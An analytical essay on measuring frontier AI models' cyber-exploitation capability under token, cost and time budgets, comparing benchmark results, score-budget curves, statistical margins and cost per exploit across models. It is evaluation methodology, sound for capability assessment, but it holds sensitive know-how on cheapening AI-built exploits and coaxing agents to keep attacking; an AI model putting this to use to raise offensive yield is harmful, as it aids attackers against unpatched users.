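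Raising the limit stopped helping most models early on. Only Fable improved significantly at every step, and even the $50 limit restricted no more than 16.9% of any model's runs. But within a single budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder tasks take more tokens and still get lower scores. A plot of cost against score for individual tasks can therefore make spending look harmful even when a larger budget would help.

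They also found that a limit can change how a model behaves. The harness showed each model how many tokens it had left at every step. In a separate test of three models, a limit of five million tokens produced slightly higher scores than no limit. They think a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer instead of continuing to explore. If they are right, a comparison has to give both models the same budget and the same information about it.

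But their conversion formula would work badly for exploit runs. It has no discount for cached input, and it assumes nine input tokens per output token, while long agent runs contain far more. At $5 and $30, it would allow Sol 7.8 million tokens for $58.50, but the example run above used 31 million tokens for that money, so the limit would stop the run at about a quarter of the intended allowance. Benchek and colleagues also used the higher of Sol's two price tiers, $10 and $45, which gave it 44% fewer tokens than $5 and $30 would have. For exploitation benchmarks, it would be better to add up the actual charges after each turn and stop the run once they reach the limit.

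### Clock time

A limit on clock time gives every model the same number of hours. It makes sense when urgency matters. For example, after a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the bug, and users who haven't installed it yet are exposed. How long an exploit takes may then matter more than its price.

Results can change a lot with the time limit. OpenAI reports that Sol succeeded on 24.9% of ExploitGym instances with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit, so the two-hour result was well below what Sol could do with more time.

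OpenAI ran these tests on an internal service that responds faster than its public one, then recalculated the times to match the public service. Some of the recalculated times exceeded the two- and six-hour limits, although the actual runs had finished within them. The 24.9% was therefore reached in two hours on the faster service, and a customer on the public service would need longer to match it.

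OpenAI later dropped the time limit when it tested Sol again for the Astra launch, saying that both models were fast enough that the limit had little effect. Sol scored 30.3% this time, lower than its earlier result with six hours. Removing the limit is unlikely to have lowered the score, so something else probably differed between the tests. A three-point gap between two published scores may therefore have nothing to do with the time allowed.

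The same time limit can also cut off some models while barely affecting others. In Wang and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.1 used an average of 118 of the 120 minutes allowed, so it must have run out of time on most instances, while GPT-5.5 averaged 70 minutes. More time might have helped GLM-5.1, but we can't tell from its two-hour score.

Clock times are also hard to reproduce. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 took about two hours on average to build its first tier 3 primitive, with a standard deviation of more than four hours, so a few runs must have been extremely slow. Its turn counts varied much less, averaging 155 with a standard deviation of 61. OpenAI left response times out of its ExploitBench chart because it considers the estimates unreliable for that benchmark.

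Users can also pay more for faster output. Astra's fast mode runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. OpenAI announced a version of Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras that generates up to 750 tokens per second. At that rate, 150,000 output tokens would take 200 seconds, and most of an exploit run would probably be spent waiting for tools.

Running several agents in parallel is another way to save time. Sol's "ultra" setting uses four by default. This setting raised the score from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can produce inputs that trigger bugs in complex software. OpenAI uses the lead agent's time as the time for such a run and adds up the tokens and costs of all four agents. This is reasonable, but a comparison based only on hours would not count the work of the other three agents.

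Time and cost figures should at least describe the same service. OpenAI's July post estimates response times using fast API speeds but costs using regular prices. If the fast speeds cost extra, as they do for Astra, no customer could get that speed at that price in the same run.

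## Measuring how the score grows with the budget

A score at one budget doesn't show how much a larger budget would raise it. Even Sol's two ExploitGym scores, at two hours and at six, are too few to predict its score at twelve. A score-budget curve plots the score at every budget up to the highest one tested, so a reader can see whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

### Building the curve

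An evaluator doesn't need a separate test for each budget. It is enough to run every attempt once with a high limit and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. An attempt that succeeded after 8 million tokens then counts as a failure at every lower budget and as a success from 8 million upwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its curves this way. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write the rule as

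S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where S(t) is the score at a budget of t tokens, N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens that attempt i had used when it first reached that score. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise. On a graded benchmark such as ExploitBench, this rule would give an agent no credit until it reached its final capability, so the evaluator should record the token count at each new capability instead.

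Suppose an agent attempts ten bugs once each, with a limit of 64 million tokens per run, and each run ends when the agent succeeds. It exploits one bug after 1 million tokens, two after 2 million, two after 4 million, and one each after 8, 16 and 32 million. It never exploits the other two.

| Limit | Score | Gain from the last doubling | Tokens used on all ten bugs | Tokens per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
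| 1M | 10% | – | 10M | 10.0M |
| 2M | 30% | 20 points | 19M | 6.3M |
| 4M | 50% | 20 points | 33M | 6.6M |
| 8M | 60% | 10 points | 53M | 8.8M |
| 16M | 70% | 10 points | 85M | 12.1M |
| 32M | 80% | 10 points | 133M | 16.6M |
| 64M | 80% | 0 points | 197M | 24.6M |

The cost per exploit, in the last column, falls and then rises as the token limit increases. At very low limits, paying for ten attempts yields almost no exploits, and at high limits most of the money goes on bugs the agent will never exploit. The cost is lowest at a limit of 2 million tokens, where the agent exploits only three of the eight bugs within its reach. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found the same dip in cost per success on their own difficult tasks, as they report in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

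An evaluator can use a high-limit run to find the scores at lower budgets only if the agent would have done the same things under a lower limit. If the harness shows the agent how many tokens it has left, as in the accounting benchmark described earlier, the agent may hurry under a low limit, so the evaluator has to run each budget separately.

Every point on the curve should also come from the same runs. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models on one simulated network attack average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five beyond that. A jump at 10 million tokens could therefore come from the change in runs rather than from the extra tokens. AISI marks that point on its chart with a dashed line.

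### Points per doubling

Evaluators usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. If the curve looks like a straight line on that scale, it follows

score = a + b × log2(tokens)

Doubling the tokens adds 1 to the logarithm, so b is the number of points gained per doubling. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so it adds about 3.3 × b points. With tokens counted in millions, a is the predicted score at 1 million tokens. Counting in thousands would change a but not b.

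In the example above, the line 30 + 10 × log2(millions of tokens) matches the scores from 4 million to 32 million tokens exactly, but it overestimates them on either side of that range. It predicts 30% at 1 million, where the agent scored 10%, and 90% at 64 million, where the agent had stalled at 80%.

AISI found roughly this relationship in its cyber tasks, reporting that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. It ran frontier models with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular ran its own tasks with a limit of 1,000 turns. Both saw success rates continue to rise well past the usual limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs were fairly cheap, averaging about $10, with none reaching $60.

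But when a score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, each further gain takes many more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The same rate would also put the score below zero under about 1 million tokens and above 100% beyond about 400 billion, so it can hold only in the middle of the curve.

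The line is straight partly because the tasks differ in how many tokens they need. Imagine 100 bugs, of which ten need between 1 and 2 million tokens to exploit, another ten need between 2 and 4 million, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets the agent exploit ten more bugs, so b is 10. If all 100 bugs needed between 4 and 8 million tokens, the same agent would go from 0% to 100% as the budget doubled from 4 to 8 million. Since b depends on the benchmark as well as the model, a slope measured on one benchmark shouldn't be used to convert a token gap into points on another.

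*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a different reason, proving that making several independent attempts at a problem and keeping the best makes an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on wins and losses against others) grow linearly with the logarithm of compute. On four open-ended benchmarks, agents such as Claude Code and Codex improved no faster than this once they had run long enough to summarize their history a few times. The proof doesn't guarantee that the success rate on an exploitation benchmark will also grow linearly with the logarithm of compute, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, whereas an Elo rating has no maximum.

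### Seven benchmarks, seven different slopes

McFadyen and colleagues studied 12 models. They tested six of them on five benchmarks outside security, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct in one condition, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other. They added existing AISI data on ten models attempting 71 hacking puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and on five models attempting a simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million.

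To see what evaluators usually miss, the study compared its high token limits with the limits evaluators normally use. Of the 61 published sources it checked, 42 gave no token limit, and for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro it had to estimate the normal limit from limits on time or turns. The table uses the top of the normal range, and its last column divides each gain by the number of doublings of the token limit.

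| Benchmark | Normal limit | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | 0.03 |

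TerminalBench's gain per doubling of the limit looks much more like FrontierMath's than SWE-Bench Pro's, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-Bench Pro as a benchmark where higher limits add little. Its total gain was small mainly because the limit rose by less than 50%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

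They also tested whether each curve had flattened by the end by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. They called the remaining growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase, which is 0.3 points per doubling. All ten models were above this threshold on the hacking puzzles, but the threshold is very low. Each model made 355 attempts at these puzzles, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would be enough to clear it. The test therefore shows that the curves hadn't gone completely flat, but not that doubling the token budget again would be worth the money.

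A curve can rise because a model solves new tasks, solves the same ones more reliably, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated each effect separately. On the hacking puzzles, their regression implies that Mythos Preview, the newest model, needed about a quarter as many output tokens as OpenAI's o3, the oldest, to solve a puzzle of average difficulty. The pattern held when they used only puzzles that every model could solve, so newer models did need fewer tokens for the same puzzles. The regression also implies that Mythos Preview's chance of solving an average puzzle at least twice in five attempts was 49 percentage points higher than o3's. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solved more problems but did not clearly use fewer tokens.

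The shape of the curve also depends on whether the agent spends its budget on one long attempt or several short ones. On the three benchmarks where agents work in a persistent environment, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only at budgets near the top of the range, such as 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Steps in exploit development also build on earlier ones, so an agent that restarts every few million tokens may never get far enough to benefit from its extra attempts.

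### Network attacks and long tasks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that an agent attacks over many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges, a 32-step corporate network attack and a seven-step industrial control system attack. Progress grew roughly with the logarithm of tokens used, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

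That 59% appears to be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate attack with 10 million tokens, and AISI later put its average at 16 with 100 million, which is about 60% more. As a share of the 32 steps, its score rose 19 percentage points, from 31% to 50%. On average, it gained a little under two steps each time the token budget doubled.

A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks like this one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it. The data cover 78 of AISI's own hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The two quantities follow a power law, so multiplying the human time by a given factor always multiplies the tokens by a fixed factor. No model finished the corporate attack,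 which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

How fast the token requirement grows is less certain. AISI gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is about 1,000 times as many tokens for 60 times as much time, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The two statements fit together better if human time grows as tokens raised to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long would then need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. AISI says the full analysis is forthcoming.

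Other measurements don't settle this. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that reasoning tokens increase about 15-fold when the tasks a model can handle take humans ten times as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds much slower growth for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming problems, with about 4.4 times as many tokens for ten times the human time. That fit leaves out every problem the model solved less than half the time, which probably removes many of the ones that take the most tokens. AISI's data have a similar gap, because a task that no agent solved within the limit has no token count to plot.

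### Why AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens

AISI tracks progress with a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. The horizon depends heavily on the token limit. AISI reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

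Yet its regular time-horizon estimates allow only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons. First, a constant limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Second, the horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, and without the limit the newest models solve even the longest tasks so often that AISI can't calculate it.

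The 2.5-million-token limit barely prevents this. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks AISI tested.

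The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, though AISI says it understates what frontier models can do. The limit also favors models that use fewer tokens, because a model that reliably solves a task in 3 million tokens gets no credit.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI has compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same tasks, so its results are a useful check on claims either company makes about the other. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

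The four rates match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105. That would be five runs on each of 21 tasks, and AISI used five runs per task for its earlier results at this level. If so, GPT-5.5 leads by three runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9 points for each of the top two models and about ±12 points for the gap between them, which is much larger than the 2.8-point gap itself. Repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, which makes each model's margin wider. Both models' lead over GPT-5.4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

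Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than this gap. AISI earlier reported 73% for it on expert tasks, and the score may have changed because the set of tasks was different.

Results on the corporate network attack, by contrast, slightly favor Mythos Preview. In its first report, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. Its score was still rising at 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. By then, AISI gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. Even if two models had equal chances of finishing, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur more than a third of the time.

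The newer version's curve had also flattened by 100 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to its high average number of completed steps. So a curve labeled "Mythos Preview" can belong to either of two versions, whose curves differ in height and shape. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two companies' models as similar in capability, which fits the puzzle results well. On the network attack, there are too few runs to tell whether Mythos Preview is ahead. The network also had no active defenders, so neither model's result shows how it would do against a defended network.

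### Efficiency or giving up

Low token use can mean that a model found a short route to an exploit or that it stopped trying. Suppose models A and B each attempt ten bugs and exploit the same five, using 2 million tokens on each. On the other five, A stops after 1 million tokens per bug and B stops after 5 million. A gets the same score with 43% of the tokens (15 million against 35 million), although it was no more efficient on any exploit it built. A's lower token use still saves money, but the results don't show whether A would have exploited more bugs with another 4 million tokens on each one it failed.

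A score-budget curve also flattens when runs end before reaching the token limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the harness stopped 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench because the model repeated essentially the same answer. A higher limit can't help such runs, which may partly explain why SWE-Bench Pro scores rose so little between 16 and 30 million tokens.

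Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up in ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues don't report what happens if a run continues after that point. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested this on ExploitBench with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns. In one condition, a run ended when the model stopped calling tools. In the other, the harness prompted the model to continue and replaced its history with a summary when the history grew too long.

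| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the model ended itself, when allowed to | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Average capabilities out of 16, when allowed to stop | 3.07 | 3.02 |
| Average capabilities out of 16, when asked to continue | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Continued runs that gained a capability after the first stop | 45.7% | 53.7% |
| Average gain after the first stop | 1.56 | 1.90 |

The last two rows are the most convincing because they compare each run with itself at the point where the model would have stopped. About half the runs produced something new after that point. The rest gained nothing, so stopping there would have saved money without lowering the score.

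The gains also shrank quickly. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities in turns 101 to 200 but 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. By then, about 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. On the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited in Lee and Brumley's tests, continuing raised DeepSeek's average from 3.51 capabilities to 5.95 and multiplied its cost by 16 (four doublings), from $0.21 to $3.36 a run.

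Results also depended on how the harness kept the model working. Kang and colleagues developed a method that restarts the model from a summary when it repeatedly stops. The method also labels the model's claims that something is impossible as unproven. With it, DeepSeek reached 6.65 capabilities on the same bugs for $2.82, more than it reached with simple continuation and at a lower cost. MiMo achieved arbitrary code execution on 5 of the 21 bugs, compared with none when it could stop freely.

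Pooled over three runs per bug, MiMo reached 67.0% of the capabilities on these bugs with the new method, up from 32.4%. Kang and colleagues calculate 58.6% for GPT-5.5 from Lee and Brumley's data. These scores don't show which model is stronger, because MiMo had 2,000 turns while GPT-5.5 had 300, and their harnesses also differed.

The models' claims of impossibility were sometimes wrong. In 43 cases DeepSeek achieved a capability that one of its summaries had called impossible, and MiMo did so in 18. The claims still carried some information: DeepSeek went on to achieve 10.6% of the capabilities it had called impossible, compared with 21.8% in runs on the same bugs where it had made no such claim. The second figure includes capabilities achieved at any point in the run, so part of the difference comes from how Kang and colleagues counted.

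These results cover two inexpensive models and one kind of target, and neither model is in OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Mythos Preview, so they don't show that Sol uses fewer tokens because it ends unsuccessful runs sooner. An evaluator with access to the runs could test this by comparing the tokens Sol and Mythos Preview used on bugs that both exploited, and by continuing the runs that each model ended itself. If Sol also used a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview on the shared successes, early stopping couldn't explain its lower token use on those bugs. If Sol's continued runs produced many new exploits, its original score was well below what it could achieve.

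## Reading a score gap together with a token gap

OpenAI reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 74.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% with about a third as many output tokens. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% with roughly the same number of tokens as Sol, which makes Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 easy to interpret. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Sol but used more tokens, so that comparison depends on how much the extra tokens raised its score.

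The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* reports that Sol used about 150,000 output tokens, which would put Mythos Preview at about 450,000. Both figures are presumably averages per attempt.

### The break-even slope

Three times as many tokens is log2(3), or 1.58 doublings. Suppose Sol's score rises by the same number of points with each doubling, as the log-linear model assumes. Sol trails by 0.7 points, so it would draw level at equal tokens if each doubling added 0.7 / 1.58 = 0.44 points. For any two models,

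break-even slope = score gap / log2(token ratio)

If the cheaper model's real slope is above this, it would win at equal spending.

A slope of 0.44 points per doubling is a low threshold. Three of the five non-security benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues studied had slopes between 1.9 and 3.5, although the other two fell below 0.44. By contrast, GPT-5.5 would need about 35 times as many tokens to make up its 25.6-point deficit to Sol, even at 5 points per doubling.

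The formula requires a token count for both models. The Decoder reports a score of around 80% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5 but gives no comparable token data. If Sol gained 3 points per doubling of output tokens, it would need about 670,000 of them to reach 80%. Mythos 5 may have used more than that or far less, so its lead can't be converted into a break-even slope.

Sol and Mythos Preview could be compared at 450,000 tokens, which requires estimating how much Sol's score would rise, or at 150,000, which requires estimating how much Mythos Preview's would fall. The table shows both comparisons, assuming that the two models' score curves have the same slope.

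| Points per doubling | Sol at 450,000 | Mythos Preview at 450,000 | Sol at 150,000 | Mythos Preview at 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| 0.44 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 69.4% |

The slopes could easily differ. If Sol's curve is flat and Mythos Preview's rises by 3 points per doubling, Sol leads by 4 points at the lower budget and trails by 0.7 at the higher one.

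The claim that Sol is more efficient therefore depends mostly on how Mythos Preview's score changes with token use. If Mythos Preview would have scored 74% with 150,000 tokens, it is as efficient as Sol, and a lower effort setting might have avoided wasting the other 300,000 tokens. A single data point per model can't rule this out.

### Whether the curves have flattened

The best evidence that Sol still improves with a larger budget comes from ExploitGym, where its score rose from 24.9% to 33.7% with three times as many hours, a gain of 5.6 points per doubling. But that rate may not apply to ExploitBench, where Sol has less room to improve. Extra tokens can't help on a bug Sol already exploits fully, and they may not help on the hardest ones either.

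ExploitBench's turn limit is another problem. If Sol's unfinished runs end at 300 turns, raising a token limit would not extend them. To use three times as many tokens, Sol would need either a higher effort setting, so that it writes more per turn, or more turns. Those are separate experiments and could give different slopes.

Lee and Brumley say that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. If so, tripling the turns would often not be enough for even one more step, and the curve would be quite flat. But their averages for Mythos Preview suggest a smaller increase per step. It reached its first tier 5 capability after 63 turns, its first tier 3 after 139 and its first tier 2 after 206. These averages leave out runs that never reached the tier, so they understate how many turns a typical bug needs. The standard deviation at tier 2 was 67 turns, so a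 run one standard deviation slower than average would take 273 turns, close to the limit of 300. Some of Mythos Preview's runs probably ended shortly before they would have gained another capability.

The coached runs in Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder* give a rough idea of Mythos Preview's slope. The harness reminds the model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission and asks it to continue if it stops early. After three quarters of the turns, it also tells the model to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach. With coaching, the average cost of an attempt rose from $203.93 to $298.59, which is 0.55 doublings. The individual bug scores presented alongside the leaderboard on the benchmark's website show an average gain of 0.37 capabilities out of 16, which is 2.3 points, or about 4 points per doubling.

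This is well above 0.44, but it is weak evidence. Coaching changes what a model does as well as how many tokens it uses, and the number of bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited fell from 18 to 16. The gain is also too small to distinguish from chance, as the next calculation shows.

A token gap can also come from the mix of results behind an average. Suppose model X fully exploits 30 of the 41 bugs, stopping at turn 120 on each, and gets only 2 capabilities on each of the other 11 after 300 turns. Model Y gets 12 capabilities on every bug and always runs to turn 300. X averages 77% and Y 75%, but X takes 168 turns on average and Y takes 300. If both write the same amount per turn, X uses 44% fewer output tokens because ExploitBench ends a run at the first full exploit. X would be the more worrying model because it fully exploits 30 bugs and Y fully exploits none, a difference that neither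 the average score nor the token count shows.

### Is 0.7 points a difference?

ExploitBench has only 41 bugs, and scores vary widely between them. In the main runs, Mythos Preview averaged 16 capabilities on some bugs and 2 on others, with a standard deviation across bugs of 4.1 capabilities. Dividing by the square root of 41 gives a standard error of 0.64 capabilities, or 4 points out of 100. This is how much the average would typically move if someone repeated the test with another 41 bugs of the same kind. The 95% margin is about twice that, so Mythos Preview's score is uncertain by about ±8 points.

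Both models attempt the same bugs, so a set of unusually easy bugs would raise both scores and leave the gap much the same. The standard error of the 0.7-point gap is therefore smaller than the roughly 5.6 points it would be if the two scores were independent, each with a standard error of 4 points.

A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each bug and measuring how much the differences vary. Per-bug scores for Sol aren't public, but the main and coached runs of Mythos Preview can stand in for two models. Here are four of the 41 bugs.

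| Bug | Main runs | Coached runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-2887 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| CVE-2025-13223 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| CVE-2023-6702 | 12.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| CVE-2024-8194 | 8.0 | 12.7 | +4.7 |
| Average of all 41 | 9.56 | 9.93 | +0.37 |

The first two bugs are 14 capabilities apart in difficulty, but both have a difference of zero, so their difficulty adds nothing to the uncertainty of the gap. Across all 41 bugs, the differences have a standard deviation of 2.1 capabilities, about half that of the scores. The standard error of the gap falls from 5.5 points to 2.0. Coaching therefore changed the score by 2.3 points, give or take 4, and the slope of 4 points per doubling could be anywhere from about −3 to 11.

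For Sol and Mythos Preview, the standard error is probably higher than 2 points, since two companies' models are likely to differ more in which bugs they can exploit than one model does with and without coaching. But OpenAI used five seeds per bug, and the 2-point figure comes from three. If luck in individual attempts explained all the variation in the differences, two more seeds would reduce the standard error from 2.0 to 1.6 points. Even then, the margin would be ±3 points, more than four times the 0.7-point gap, so ExploitBench can't show which of the two models is ahead.

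It can say that Sol is ahead of GPT-5.5. A gap of 25.6 points is more than four standard errors even without pairing.

Differences in settings can also change a score by more than 0.7 points. The per-bug scores put Mythos Preview at about 60%, but the leaderboard on the same website lists it at 68%, probably because that figure pools the three attempts at each bug. OpenAI reports 74.2% for the same model. Pooling can't explain the gap for GPT-5.5. Even if it had every capability in each tier it reached in Lee and Brumley's main runs, its pooled score would be at most 35%, while OpenAI reports 47.9%. OpenAI says it ran all models with "reasoning continuity", which presumably keeps a model's reasoning available to it in later turns and may have raised the scores. So a reader should never subtract a score in one publication from a score in another.

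### Resampling by bug

The standard error is a shortcut that works for simple averages. Resampling also works for token ratios and cost per exploit, which are harder to handle with a formula. For Sol and Mythos Preview, an evaluator would

1. list the 41 bugs, keeping all ten attempts at each bug together (five by each model);
2. draw 41 bugs at random from the list, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all;
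3. calculate the score gap and the token ratio for that draw;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator has to draw whole bugs. Drawing individual attempts from each model's 205 would treat repeated attempts at one bug as separate evidence, and could make the margin less than half as wide as it should be.

This procedure suits a reader who wants to know how the models would compare on similar bugs. A reader who cares only about these 41 bugs should keep the list fixed and resample the attempts within each bug. The margin of error then reflects only random variation between runs, so it is usually narrower.

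Either version needs the score and token count of every attempt. OpenAI's June announcement doesn't include these or even the average scores, so outsiders can't do the calculation for Sol. Lee and Brumley have released transcripts for the public models they tested, so outsiders can do it for those models.

Pass-or-fail benchmarks need less data, because comparing two models takes only each model's total and the number of instances both solved. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 instances and GPT-5.5 on 120, and Wang and colleagues report that 91 of these were the same. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on 66 instances where GPT-5.5 failed, and the reverse happened on 29. The gap is 37 out of 898 instances, or 4.1 points, with a margin of ±3.3 points if the results are treated as independent and ±2.1 if they are paired. Either way, Mythos Preview's lead on that test is hard to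 attribute to chance.

### Cost per exploit on ExploitGym

Tokens matter to most buyers because they cost money. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 each on average. All 898 attempts therefore cost about $31,000, or $259 for each of the 120 successes.

The table does the same for the other models. The range shows how much the result could vary if chance affected only the number of successes and total spending stayed fixed.

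| Model | Successes | Cost per exploit | 95% range | Average cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $259 | $220–$310 | $22.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $423 | $330–$550 | $12.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $436 | $210–$900 | $8.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $675 | $390–$1,180 | $8.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $1,303 | $800–$2,140 | $8.08 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $1,435 | $560–$3,690 | $3.75 |

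The last column covers only successful attempts, and its ranking of the models is nearly the reverse of the ranking by cost per exploit. GLM-5.1 has the lowest cost per successful attempt but the highest cost per exploit, and the reverse is true of GPT-5.5.

An average over successes leaves out the failures, which took 91% of GPT-5.5's spending and more than 99% of GLM-5.1's. It also covers different bugs for each model. GLM-5.1 succeeded on only four, which were probably among the easiest, and easy bugs are cheap for any model. GPT-5.5's average includes many harder bugs, so each hard bug it exploits makes it look more expensive. An attacker would pay $3.75 for an exploit from GLM-5.1 only if they knew in advance which four bugs to try.

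Opus 4.7 cost a third as much per exploit as Opus 4.6, although it had fewer than half as many successes. Its cost was low because it tended to abandon attempts early, which kept its average attempt to $3.40, less than half the cost of its average success. Wang and colleagues also ran it one effort level below the maximum, which they used for Opus 4.6.

Stopping early can be sensible, as Opus 4.6 shows. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, it found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes. In the two-hour test, its average attempt lasted 67 minutes. If costs accrue at a steady rate, stopping every attempt after 30 minutes would have reduced its cost per exploit to about $590 or less. Most of the difference between the two Claude models therefore seems to come from when they stop.

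Even so, Opus 4.7's $436 is based on seven successes, and its range easily includes GPT-5.4's $423. A buyer who needs 50 exploits couldn't get them from Opus 4.7 at that price anyway, because one pass through the whole benchmark produced only seven.

The result also depends on what counts as an exploit. An attacker who wants control of the target and doesn't care which bug provides it would count every captured flag. That lowers the cost per exploit to $148 for GPT-5.5 (210 flags) and $543 for Opus 4.6 (36 flags).

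Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview. It would match GPT-5.5's $259 if its average attempt cost about $45. On ExploitBench, an attempt cost an estimated $204 for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5. The two benchmarks have different harnesses and limits, but it seems unlikely that a Mythos Preview attempt would cost less than a quarter as much on ExploitGym as on ExploitBench.

### Cost per exploit on ExploitBench

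The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the full Mythos Preview test cost about $36,428 for 122 attempts, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness cost about $3,075 for 123. It also reports that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on two. That works out to about $1,735 per top-tier result for Mythos Preview and $1,538 for GPT-5.5.

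The first of these is wrong because the cost and the count describe different runs. Dividing $36,428 by 122 gives $298.59, exactly the average cost of Mythos Preview's coached attempts, which fully exploited 16 bugs. Cheng and colleagues explain that the count of 21 bugs combines the coached and main runs. Together, those runs cost about $61,500, or $2,929 per bug.

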